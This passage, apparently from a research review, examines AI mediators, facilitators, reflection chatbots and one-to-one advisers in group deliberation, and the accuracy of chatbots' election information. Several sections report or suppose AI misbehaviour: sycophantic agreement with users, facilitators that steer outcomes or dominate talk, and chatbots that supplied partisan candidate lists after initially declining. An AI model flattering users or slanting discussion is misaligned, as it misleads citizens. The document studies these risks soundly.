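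They suggest working in layers. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, each with its own statement. The AI would then look for common ground among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But layering could also exclude a minority's views. Suppose 30% of the people at every table oppose a plan. If the majority's preferred text wins at each table, all 100 statements may favor the plan, leaving the opponents' view out of the next level.

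A larger system also doesn't reduce the work for each participant. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. That would save time, but people who delegate may never reconsider their own views.

### Guaranteeing minorities an influence

Tessler and colleagues observed an average minority weight of 0.36, but the voting rule does not guarantee it. If three members of a group of five rank statement M first among 16 candidates and the other two rank it last, M beats every other statement by three votes to two. It therefore wins under the Schulze method, however much the minority dislikes it.

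Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that a statement of common ground should meet a stricter standard, the "proportional veto core", which the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s. It gives every group of like-minded people a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition blocks a statement if all its members prefer a large enough set of alternatives:

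share of alternatives they all prefer > 1 − coalition's share of the voters

The two dissenters are 40% of the group, so they can block any statement if they both prefer more than 60% of the candidates to it. With 16 candidates, that means at least ten. They both prefer the other 15 to M, so they can block it. Either dissenter could also block M alone, because 15 out of 16 is more than the 80% threshold for one person in five. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block.

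Chooi and colleagues also measure how far a statement falls short. Its "critical epsilon" is the smallest addition to the right-hand side of the inequality that would prevent any coalition from blocking the statement. Zero is the best value, and M's is 15/16 − 0.6, or about 0.34.

A simple procedure finds a suitable statement. The software generates many candidates, then repeatedly picks a participant at random and removes that person's least favorite remaining candidate until one is left. Chooi and colleagues prove that the result is very likely to be within a chosen tolerance of the core. The number of candidates needed does not depend on the size of the population, so the method suits large groups. But it grows roughly with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many candidates. Chooi and colleagues also prove that no other method can do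 substantially better in the worst case.

They tested several voting rules on voters that a language model simulated from descriptions of fictional Americans. Each topic had 100 voters and 100 statements, but each rule could use only 20 of each. On abortion, the average critical epsilon was 0.0008 for a rule designed to stay within the veto core, 0.011 for the Schulze method and 0.087 for choosing the statement with the most first-place votes. The Schulze method therefore did quite well on average, and the case for replacing it rests mainly on groups like the one that chose M.

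Language models that wrote their own common-ground statements also did well when the simulated population was politically mixed. But when the voters were conservative, a model given 20 of their statements on abortion wrote compromises with an average critical epsilon of 0.23, worse than the 0.18 for a statement picked at random. The veto-based rule stayed at 0.001. The voters were simulated, but the result suggests that a model may write toward a default middle ground, which can be far from the middle of the group it serves.

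A veto cannot fully correct for this, because its strength depends on which candidates the model generates. The two dissenters in the example can together eliminate six of the 16 statements, so if the model writes ten variations on the majority's view, at least four will survive. Chooi and colleagues therefore say that the source of the candidates must be broadly acceptable to the voters. The first election in the Habermas Machine also uses predicted rankings. If the reward model mispredicts the preferences of people who write in nonstandard English, a risk Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, their vetoes could be used against the wrong statements.

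## AI facilitators and reflection aids in small-group experiments

Unlike the Habermas Machine, an AI facilitator lets people talk to one another. A reflection aid is a chatbot that questions each person beforehand to prepare them for a discussion without AI. Several randomized experiments have tested these tools on live groups, usually paid strangers typing in a chat window for a few minutes. Results differ widely, largely because the experiments gave the groups different tasks.

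### Dividing money among charities

Parisi and colleagues had $7,200 to distribute among nine charities, and each group discussed three of them at a time. They scored agreement within each group from 0 to 100 and found that neither kind of facilitator raised it significantly. Scores had little room to rise because the median was already 91 after the first round's discussion. Everyone had read the same descriptions, and agreeing gave a group more say over the money. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a facilitator could help people who really disagree.

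Facilitation changed how the money was divided among charities. Compared with having no facilitator, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less when the facilitator followed a list of discussion failures and remedies, and 3.8 points less when the facilitator mainly summarized. The larger drop is about a sixth of the 33% each charity would receive in an equal three-way split. The researchers had not planned this analysis as a main test, and testing nine charities with two facilitators gives 18 chances of a false positive. But both shifts had p-values below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

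Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them. For example, if one participant wants to give 70% to housing for orphans and the facilitator's recap presents that figure as a proposal, the others may start bargaining from 70% instead of from an equal split. That extra weight counts as steering by the AI, even though the proposal came from a participant. But this explanation is incomplete, because repeating unusual proposals should raise a charity's share in some groups and lower it in others. For one charity to lose on average, either the unusual proposals tended to give it a small share or the facilitators repeated them selectively.

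Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure that everyone was heard. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because their measurements showed no improvement. Participants rated how heard they felt at 4.5 on average on a five-point scale without a facilitator, and 4.4 with either kind. Turns were no more evenly shared with a facilitator, and the three participants together sent 14 messages per round instead of 15.

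The term may be a little too strong. The praise came from people explaining why they liked a facilitated round, so it doesn't represent everyone, and ratings of 4.5 out of 5 had little room to rise. Counting turns also doesn't show whether anyone took up what a quiet person said. But there is no sign that the facilitator made the discussion more equal, and an organizer who relied on participants' comments would have concluded that it did.

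The facilitators also took up a lot of the conversation. The summarizing facilitator wrote 186 words per five-minute round, while the three participants together wrote 128. In the smaller study, which compared three models, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words per round and the participants 100. People liked Claude 4.5 Haiku least, although it wrote much less than the other two models and left slightly more room for human messages. Training facilitators on what people say they prefer may therefore produce ones that talk too much.

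### Tasks with a right answer

Psychologists have long used the hidden-profile task to study how groups pool information. The task gives each member different facts, so the group can identify the best option only by combining them. Suppose three people must choose between two sites for a clinic. Site A has six advantages, but each person knows only a different two. Site B has three advantages, which everybody knows. All three people therefore prefer B, although A would win by six to three if they pooled what they knew. Real groups often fail to pool their information because they spend their time repeating facts that everyone already has.

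Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a task of this kind. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job, knowing that the right one had the most attributes rated "exceptional". Each candidate had ten attributes. All three participants saw the same four, and each also saw two that the others did not.

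The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could not reveal the answer. Every ten seconds, it checked the chat for new messages and used GPT-5 to score how helpful three kinds of message would be: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate argument when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, the facilitator wrote and sent that kind of message. In some groups everyone saw the same messages, and in others each member had a private facilitator.

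Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) got the right answer, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with either form of facilitation. The estimated improvement is large but imprecise. If a third of unfacilitated groups succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the two AI conditions combined corresponds to a success rate of about 38% to 73%.

A group counted as right only if all three members chose the correct candidate, so this measure combines accuracy with agreement. Facilitated groups had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from persuading the third member when two already had the answer. When the facilitator addressed the whole group, members also shared somewhat more information, revealing an average of 2.3 private attributes of the right candidate instead of 1.7. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, which was not a significant increase,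 but they did just as well.

An earlier experiment found that sharing more information was not enough. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. If each good fact counts as plus one and each bad fact as minus one, the best city scored 6 on all the facts together and its nearest rival scored 2. But on the facts each person held, the rival scored 3 and the best city only 1 or 2.

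GPT-4o sent these groups a message every 90 seconds, often calling on a silent member by name. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. A facilitator can therefore broaden actual as well as perceived participation, at least when it asks particular people for what they know. Groups with GPT-4o also brought up about three more of the 30 facts on average.

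Although the facilitator got people to share facts, only 23% of groups with it chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the groups had simply added up the facts they mentioned, about 60% would have chosen the best city in both conditions. Their choices depended much more on what they had heard about the rival than on what they had heard about the best city.

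Córdova and colleagues credit their success to better-targeted messages, including the devil's advocate, which the GPT-4o facilitator lacked. That may be right, but their task was also easier. Their participants knew how to identify the right candidate, while Alsobay and colleagues' groups had to judge how much friendly residents or humid weather should matter. Members of the hiring groups started with evidence for different candidates, which gave them a reason to compare it, whereas all five people in a city group had evidence for the same wrong city. The hiring groups could also earn a bonus for a unanimous correct answer. Finally, GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time.

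### Why a political question is different

Some political discussion does resemble a hidden-profile task. A panel discussing a hospital closure may include a nurse who knows that the night bus doesn't reach the next nearest hospital. If nobody asks her, the panel will decide without that fact. A facilitator that prompts her to share it improves the discussion, whatever the panel concludes.

But unlike a hidden-profile task, a political question isn't settled once everyone has the same facts. Two people can agree on how often live facial recognition misidentifies someone and still disagree about whether the police should use it, because one cares more about privacy and the other about catching criminals. Bringing a holdout round to the right answer is a success in the hiring task, but a holdout on facial recognition may have no mistake to correct, and unanimity might only mean that they gave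 up.

When a task has a right answer, a bad facilitator is also easy to detect, because its groups will make more mistakes. A devil's advocate has to decide when a group is agreeing too fast and which alternative to press. If it challenged agreement on higher taxes more often than agreement on lower taxes, there would be no accuracy score to reveal the bias, because political discussion has no right answer to score against. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their kind of facilitator would help in such cases.

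### Reflecting before the discussion

A reflection aid avoids some of these risks because it takes no part in the group discussion. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 1,173 Americans read a short factual briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance mainly for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot about their view, some wrote about it alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. They then discussed the policy for ten minutes in groups of three.

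The chatbot was instructed to help people explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It was told not to argue for either side, praise or criticize anyone's position, or try to make people less extreme, and to keep each reply to two or three sentences at most. People who wrote alone received much the same questions as a list.

Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions as scored by the DQI, by 0.31 standard deviations over the video groups and 0.27 over those who had written alone. The first difference means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Besides the doubts about using the same AI as chatbot and judge, the result is complicated by an instruction for the chatbot to spend the last minutes summarizing the person's viewpoint. Participants may therefore have entered the discussion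 with a ready-made statement of their case, and some of the better justification in their messages could have come from that summary rather than from clearer thinking.

The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start (0.38 standard deviations compared with the video) and not in like-minded groups. That makes sense, since respect for counterarguments matters little in a group where nobody raises them. But the difference is less certain than it appears, because only 88 of the 391 groups were like-minded and the public broadcasting topic produced far more of them than the other topics did.

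The chatbot also affected when people reconsidered their answers. The table shows how answers moved on a seven-point scale. The last row shows how much the distance between a group's two most extreme members fell during the discussion.

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer during the seven minutes | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change during the seven minutes | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
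| Average change from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing during the discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

After watching an irrelevant video, 17.4% of people changed their answer, which indicates how much of the change is noise. Chatbot users changed more than the video group before the discussion and less during it, so all three conditions had moved about equally far by the end. Chatbot users also said after the seven minutes that they understood the other side's reasons slightly better than people in the other two conditions did, but this difference was no longer significant after the discussion. The chatbot apparently just brought forward changes that a conversation with two strangers would have produced anyway.

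Li and colleagues take the equal amounts of opinion change as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people. The direction of change also matters, and it was the same in all three conditions. Opinion moved against facial recognition and Medicaid work requirements and hardly moved on public broadcasting. Since opinion moved the same way among people who had never used the chatbot, the chatbot can't have shifted it very far, although the experiment could have missed a small effect.

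It is less clear that the chatbot brought groups closer together. The chatbot groups narrowed most, but Li and colleagues give p-values for the narrowing within each condition, not for the differences between conditions. They also measured the narrowing from a survey taken after the preparation. Three people might start at 2, 4 and 6, move to 1, 4 and 6 while preparing, and return to 2, 4 and 6 during the discussion. Their range would narrow by a point during the discussion, but they would end as far apart as they started. Comparing the first survey with the last would show whether anything like this happened.

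In the chatbot groups, every participant had prepared with the chatbot. Outside an experiment, perhaps one person in three would do so, and nobody yet knows whether one prepared person improves a discussion for the others or just dominates it.

### Stanford's Socratic dialogue and "Dynamic Deliberation"

Two Stanford working papers test related ideas in less conventional discussions. *Beyond argumentation* reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants in total. Both ran on deliberation.io, an open-source website that Pei, Enríquez and colleagues (2025) built and describe in *DELIBERATION.IO*. Organizers can combine modules such as Socratic dialogue, charts of other people's answers and voting on comments.

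The first experiment was about whether people with mental illness should be allowed to buy guns. Its preregistration, in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), describes five conditions. A chatbot questioned some people about their reasoning without offering opinions. Others wrote a paragraph alone, talked to a chatbot about their emotions, had a chatbot correct their grammar, or waited for two minutes. The grammar condition is a clever control because those people also used AI and wrote about guns, but got no help with their thinking.

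Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing, emotional support or grammar correction did. A second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter ID. Participants with extreme views again became more moderate, donated more to causes associated with the other party and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Changes in donations are harder to dismiss as politeness than changes in survey answers. Only some of the effects lasted a month.

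The transcripts suggest that people moderated their views because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. That fits the small gain in understanding opponents that Li and colleagues found. But the effects were concentrated among people who had been unsure of their views, tended to follow political leaders' cues, and rarely talked to people from the other party. They may have had the most to gain from thinking the question through, but they may also have been the easiest to influence. They felt no less in control than other participants, but people may not notice when they have been steered.

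These participants could vote on comments but did not hold a live discussion, so the study shows how Socratic questions affect individuals. *Beyond Moderation* tests a more social procedure called "Dynamic Deliberation". Between rounds of online discussion, the AI drafts consensus statements for people to vote on, then suggests a focus for the next round to refine and extend the emerging agreement. The paper reports more nuanced conversations and outcomes that participants preferred, with the strongest effects among people who started with the most extreme views.

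This combines a mediator with a facilitator and gives the AI some control over the agenda, which the organizers of a Deliberative Poll set in advance. An AI that steers each round towards emerging consensus will tend to leave the deepest disagreements until last or omit them. People may well enjoy such a conversation more, but the charity experiments showed that enjoyment is a poor guide to whether every view was treated fairly.

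### Why the results differ

The four experiments with live groups differ in nearly every respect that could matter.

| Experiment | Task | Group size and discussion time | Extra reward | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parisi and colleagues | Divide money among charities | 3 people, 5 minutes | More say over donations if members agree | No facilitator |
| Alsobay and colleagues | Find the best city | 5 people, 10 minutes | None | No facilitator, an on-screen reminder, or an untrained human |
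| Córdova and colleagues | Find the best candidate | 3 people, at least 5 minutes | Bonus if all choose correctly | No facilitator |
| Li and colleagues | Discuss a policy | 3 people, 10 minutes | Bonus for the most active participants | Writing alone or an unrelated video |

A facilitator can only help with a problem the group has. The charity groups were already close to agreement, while two thirds of the hiring groups failed without help. Groups discussing Medicaid in a Deliberative Poll would have a different problem, since they start far apart and nobody asks them to agree.

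Rewards matter for a similar reason. People who are rewarded for agreeing, as they were in the charity and hiring tasks, have a motive to accept whatever the facilitator proposes. Li and colleagues' participants had no such motive, because they knew there was a bonus for engagement but not how the researchers would measure it.

Longer deliberation could make a slanted AI summary either more or less influential. In a five-minute chat, a single recap fills much of the screen and participants have little chance to correct it. Over a weekend, they would have more time to object, but the AI could also repeat the slanted summary in several sessions. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show which effect is stronger.

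The apparent size of a benefit can depend on the comparison condition. In the city experiment, groups facilitated by GPT-4o brought up 2.9 more facts than groups with no help, but only 1.6 more than groups shown a one-sentence on-screen reminder to share what they knew. The comparison with the reminder matters to anyone considering paying for a facilitator.

AI facilitators also differ in their instructions. The bot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) adds arguments the group has not raised. Other bots only manage the conversation, but the wording of their instructions still makes a difference. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model study 432 facilitated conversations and write its own rules for when to speak and what to say. The same rules served for open discussion, negotiation and consensus-building.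 In 462 new conversations, a facilitator with these rules used 29% fewer words than facilitators with prompts the researchers had written for each task. Participants also felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction.

That is encouraging after the wordy facilitators in the charity experiments. But Liu and colleagues compared two studies they ran one after the other, so differences between the participants could explain some of the improvement. Every group also had an AI facilitator, so the results can't show whether the groups would have been better off without one.

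An experiment on about 400 Finnish students in spring 2026 is better designed to separate the causes. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues independently varied whether students used AI to learn about the topic and whether AI helped integrate their viewpoints. By comparing the four combinations, the researchers can tell whether AI is useful for learning, for integrating viewpoints, or only when used for both. They planned to measure knowledge, attitudes and trust, which most of the chat experiments left out. However, the topic was the use of AI in higher education, so using the tools may itself have changed students' opinions about it. The conference abstract describes the design but gives no results.

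### The missing human facilitator

Of these experiments, only Alsobay and colleagues' included a human facilitator, who was another paid participant who had just read the instructions. The human facilitators' messages were chatty and averaged nine words, compared with 79 for GPT-4o's. They called on individual members much less often than GPT-4o did, and their groups brought up fewer facts. Their groups chose the best city 30% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o's groups. With 70 groups in each condition, the margin of error on that difference is about plus or minus 15 percentage points, so the experiment cannot show which kind of facilitator was better at helping groups decide.

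Parisi and colleagues and Córdova and colleagues both defend leaving out human facilitators, arguing that hardly anyone hires one for a short meeting. Professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, according to prices collected by Alsobay and colleagues. For a staff meeting or an online forum, the realistic alternative to an AI facilitator is no facilitator, so an unfacilitated control group is the right comparison.

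Mini-publics usually have trained moderators, so their organizers need to know whether an AI would do as well. The Finnish Citizens' Parliament compared trained moderators with the speaking queue and timer on the platform that Gelauff and colleagues built, but none of these experiments has compared them with a language model that writes its own messages. A fair test would randomly assign groups to a trained moderator, an AI facilitator or the speaking queue alone, give them all the same briefing and a divisive political topic, and let them talk for hours instead of minutes. It should also check whether all the AI groups drift in the same direction. Human moderators have slants too, but they are unlikely to all share the same one, as copies of a single model probably would.

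## One-to-one AI advisers compared directly with deliberative polls

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether conversations with an AI adviser change opinions the way a Deliberative Poll does. They reused the polls' survey questions, so they could compare the results for each proposal.

### Putting the polls' proposals to a chatbot

The benchmark contains 65 proposals from four American samples. Nine proposals on taxes and benefits come from the 2019 Dallas event, 12 from the 2021 climate poll, and eight from a 2022 poll on voting rules. The other 36, on how chatbots should behave, come from the American part of Meta's 2023 forum.

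The researchers randomly assigned each of the 4,088 participants one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic, and the rest chatted about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the chat.

The instructions to participants encouraged them to explore their own views and use the chatbot as a discussion partner. In the policy chats, the models were told only to keep their name and maker secret, according to Hewitt and colleagues' supplement. The experiment therefore measured how much the models influence people without being told to persuade them. Participants sent an average of 6.6 messages in about ten minutes, and 72% found the conversation enjoyable.

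### The averages moved the same way

About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the chat had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots. Participants in the 21 pooled Deliberative Polls moved by about 2 points, after far more preparation and discussion. All these figures include some careless answers.

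The chats tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. This association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). Among people who talked about travel, neither association was significant (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic, rather than simply using a chatbot, changed people's views.

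That conclusion is reasonable, but the travel group is weaker evidence for it than the p-values suggest. Only about 85 people per topic talked about travel, compared with about 255 who discussed the policy, so random error in the travel group's averages is about 1.7 times as large, and an association of the same strength would be harder to detect. Also, finding a significant association in one group but not the other does not prove that the associations differ.

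The p-values do not measure how closely the chats tracked the polls either. Random error in both sets of averages makes the association look weaker than it is. But answers to related proposals tend to move together, so 65 proposals on 12 topics provide less evidence than 65 unrelated ones would.

A political slant in the chatbot could also produce some of the agreement. Almost all the opinion shifts in the climate poll were towards doing more about climate change, and a chatbot with a progressive slant would shift its users' opinions the same way. The Dallas proposals are a better test because participants there turned against some government spending, including the savings bond for newborns. If support for the bond also fell after the chats, a simple progressive slant would be a poor explanation.

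The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable and rated GPT-5 lower on most qualities. Kroner Dale and colleagues find the similarity encouraging, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error on the difference between two models on one topic is about ±0.6 points, so the study could easily miss a slant peculiar to one model. Similar effects also would not rule out a slant shared by all six.

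### The spread did not

In the deliberative polls, people's opinions moved closer together. The standard deviation of opinions fell by an average of 0.13, and the partisan gap fell by 0.31 points (p = 0.02). After the one-to-one AI chats, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, while the partisan gap barely changed (+0.03, p = 0.71).

Averages can agree even when the spread moves in opposite directions. In the invented example below, four people start at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on each of three proposals, giving each proposal an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.6.

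| | After a poll | Change in average | Standard deviation | After a chat | Change in average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 5, 6, 7, 8 | +1.5 | 1.3 | 2, 5, 8, 9 | +1 | 3.2 |
| Proposal B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | +0.5 | 1.3 | 1, 4, 7, 10 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Proposal C | 2, 3, 5, 6 | −1 | 1.8 | 1, 2, 5, 8 | −1 | 3.2 |

Across the three proposals, the average changes in the poll and the chat have a correlation of 0.99, so a benchmark that compared only averages would rate this chatbot as nearly perfect. But the poll moved the four people's views closer together on every proposal, while the chat moved them further apart. On proposal A, for example, the poll moved the strongest opponent from 2 to 5, while the chat left that person at 2 and moved the supporters further up.

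The real differences were much smaller. If opinions start with a standard deviation of 3, raising it by 0.1 increases the variance by about 7%, and lowering it by 0.13 reduces the variance by about 8%.

It is also uncertain whether the chats widened the spread. The spread increased significantly from participants' earlier answers (p < 0.01), but this increase did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). It is safer to conclude that a ten-minute chat did not bring participants' views closer together.

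The polls' figure of −0.13 may be too demanding a benchmark, since it is a simple before-and-after change. In the full 2023 Meta forum, which included three other countries, variance fell more than half as much in the control group as among participants, so much of the participants' convergence might have happened without deliberation. The fall in the partisan gap is more likely to be due to deliberation, because in Dallas the gap narrowed significantly compared with the control group on most of the proposals that divided the parties.

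### Is sycophancy to blame?

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chats may not have reduced polarization because the models tend to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). Someone who mildly supports a wealth tax may get agreement and more reasons to support it, while a mild opponent may get agreement and more reasons to oppose it. In a Deliberative Poll, both would have met people who disagreed with them. The researchers did not test this explanation, and Kroner Dale and colleagues say they are not sure.

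Sycophancy isn't needed to explain a wider spread. The variance after a conversation depends on how much people's changes differ and on how those changes relate to their starting opinions:

variance after = variance before + variance of changes + 2 × covariance of starting opinions and changes

Suppose the starting standard deviation is 3, so the variance is 9. If each conversation takes its own course and people's changes are unrelated to their starting views, the covariance between the two is zero. Changes with a standard deviation of 0.8 would then raise the variance to 9.64 and the standard deviation to 3.1, which would account for the whole observed rise without any flattery. In Dallas, by contrast, people with extreme views moved towards the middle, which made the covariance negative.

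People who had answered 5 because they had no real opinion may also have used the chat to form one. The spread would then grow because undecided people took sides, which is hardly a failure of deliberation. Users also choose what to ask, so someone who asks only how a wealth tax would be enforced may never learn that it could drive investment abroad, even if the model would have given both sides when asked.

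If sycophancy is the cause, supporters should become more supportive and opponents more opposed, compared with people who talked about travel. If undecided people are taking sides, most of the change should be among people who started near the middle. The existing before-and-after answers could help distinguish these explanations, and the transcripts would show how often the models agreed with users or raised objections.

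The only direct evidence on sycophantic instructions comes from a different kind of task, in which people in Britain researched political issues with GPT-4o (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). In a trial with 1,711 participants, some used a version instructed to support whatever they already believed. Their beliefs changed no differently from those of participants who used the ordinary version.

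This is weak evidence against the sycophancy explanation. Participants were looking up facts rather than exploring their own opinions, and ordinary GPT-4o may already have been agreeable. The study's measure of extremism also counted only people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, so it would miss a mild supporter who became a strong one. A better test would randomly assign people to an ordinary chatbot, one told to agree with them, or one told to raise the best objections to their view, and compare the spread of opinion in each group.

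Chatbots can adapt political answers to the person asking. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which NPR reporters posed as three New York voters (a liberal, a conservative and an independent) and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, four gave the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates matching their stated preferences, but none gave the independent a list. Voters may find this matching useful, and it is not the same as flattery. But an adviser that only matches candidates to a voter's priorities does not question those priorities, whereas another citizen might.

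### Other limits of the comparison

The chat participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They resembled the American population fairly well in age, sex and ethnicity, but they were not a random sample. People who earn money online may be unusually comfortable with chatbots. Participants in the deliberative polls had agreed to a much more demanding task.

The polls were also two to six years old when the chat results appeared. Hewitt and colleagues chose topics they thought had changed little, and left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed. That was sensible, but it removed one of the subjects on which the parties had moved closer together in Dallas. Using the polls as a benchmark also requires assuming that another random sample of Americans would have changed their views in much the same way, as Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge.

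More than half of the proposals are about chatbots. Democrats and Republicans have no long-standing disagreement over questions such as whether a chatbot should have an edgy personality, so there was probably little partisan gap to close. The company that makes the adviser also has an interest in how people answer these questions. Hewitt and colleagues say a model deserves particular scrutiny if it moves people away from the polls' results in a direction that benefits the company behind it.

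Participants were surveyed only immediately after the chat, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted even a week. Most of the opinion change from the Dallas deliberative poll had faded ten months later. All six AI models date from 2025, and newer ones may influence people differently.

### Learning from an adviser

DeliberationBench measured opinions but not knowledge. Other experiments have tested whether people learn about politics from a chatbot, usually by comparing it with a search engine.

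In the main trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a control. Research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones. Chatbot users finished about 6% to 10% faster than search engine users.

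The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that ran the trial, says that knowledge rose almost exactly as much with either tool. The averages support that, but the margin of error is too wide to establish it. On the scale of the statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective.

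Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.05 in either direction would be negligible. Their interval contains this whole range, which they count as evidence of equality. The usual equivalence test instead requires the interval to fit inside the range. So the trial shows that people learned from chatbots, with no sign that they learned less than from search, but it does not prove that the two are equally good.

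People in the trial also became more favorable to progressive positions after their research, by about as much with a search engine as with a chatbot. If ordinary web pages move people the same way, the opinion changes in DeliberationBench may have come from the information available rather than from a slant peculiar to the chatbot. However, the British trial used different questions, and online information can have a slant of its own.

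American studies found similar effects on learning. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no help in two experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but not substantively more than Google users. Semra Sevi and colleagues tested a chatbot that discussed each person's policy priorities, in three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who supported no party. According to Macdonald (2026), they found large effects on knowledge.

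In a Deliberative Poll, an AI adviser would replace a vetted briefing and a panel of experts rather than a search engine. The most relevant comparison is a trial by Ash, Galletta and Opocher of BallotBot, a chatbot with access to California's official voter guide for the November 2024 referendums. They randomly assigned California voters to use either the chatbot or an ordinary digital guide. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. The chatbot also made finding information feel less burdensome for people who had known little beforehand.

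This suggests that a chatbot can make vetted material easier to use, but not that it can replace the people who vet it. An organizer could give participants such a tool alongside the usual briefing while people still choose the facts. The result provides little evidence about general-purpose chatbots that draw on the open web.

*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) relates features of chatbots' explanations to changes in users' political knowledge and confidence. It concludes that engagement and political efficacy (a person's confidence in their ability to understand and influence politics) matter more than the explanations themselves. This fits the earlier finding that people take information more seriously when they expect to justify their judgments, which chatbot users usually don't expect to do.

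None of these results shows whether people reason better with what they have learned. Researchers behind CivicChats, a set of chatbots for discussing ballot measures, are testing this in a preregistered study. According to the University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*, the study compares the chatbots with non-chatbot alternatives and measures how well people understand the tradeoffs and justify their positions.

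### How often the answers are wrong

A group can become better informed on average by relying on a source that is often wrong. Suppose 60 out of 100 voters know their registration deadline, and all 100 ask a chatbot that gets it right 86% of the time. If everyone believes the answer, 86 will know the deadline, up from 60. But about eight of the 60 who already knew it will now believe the wrong date and may miss the deadline.

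Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers put common voter questions to seven AI services, using the exact wording of popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, going to vote on the wrong day (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). NPR also reported the results (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

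The services differed widely in accuracy. According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of its safeguards may not have been active because part of the test used its developer interface. According to Bot Mutiny, the project said its own check had found comparable answers on the website. The services refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

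More demanding requests produced other errors. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots, for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Some errors came from websites that appeared to have been written with AI.

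Chatbots do better on some other questions. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they correctly debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. One expert said that rate would delight a teacher whose students were using a search engine. States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy was improving, but the two services it tested still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers and directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

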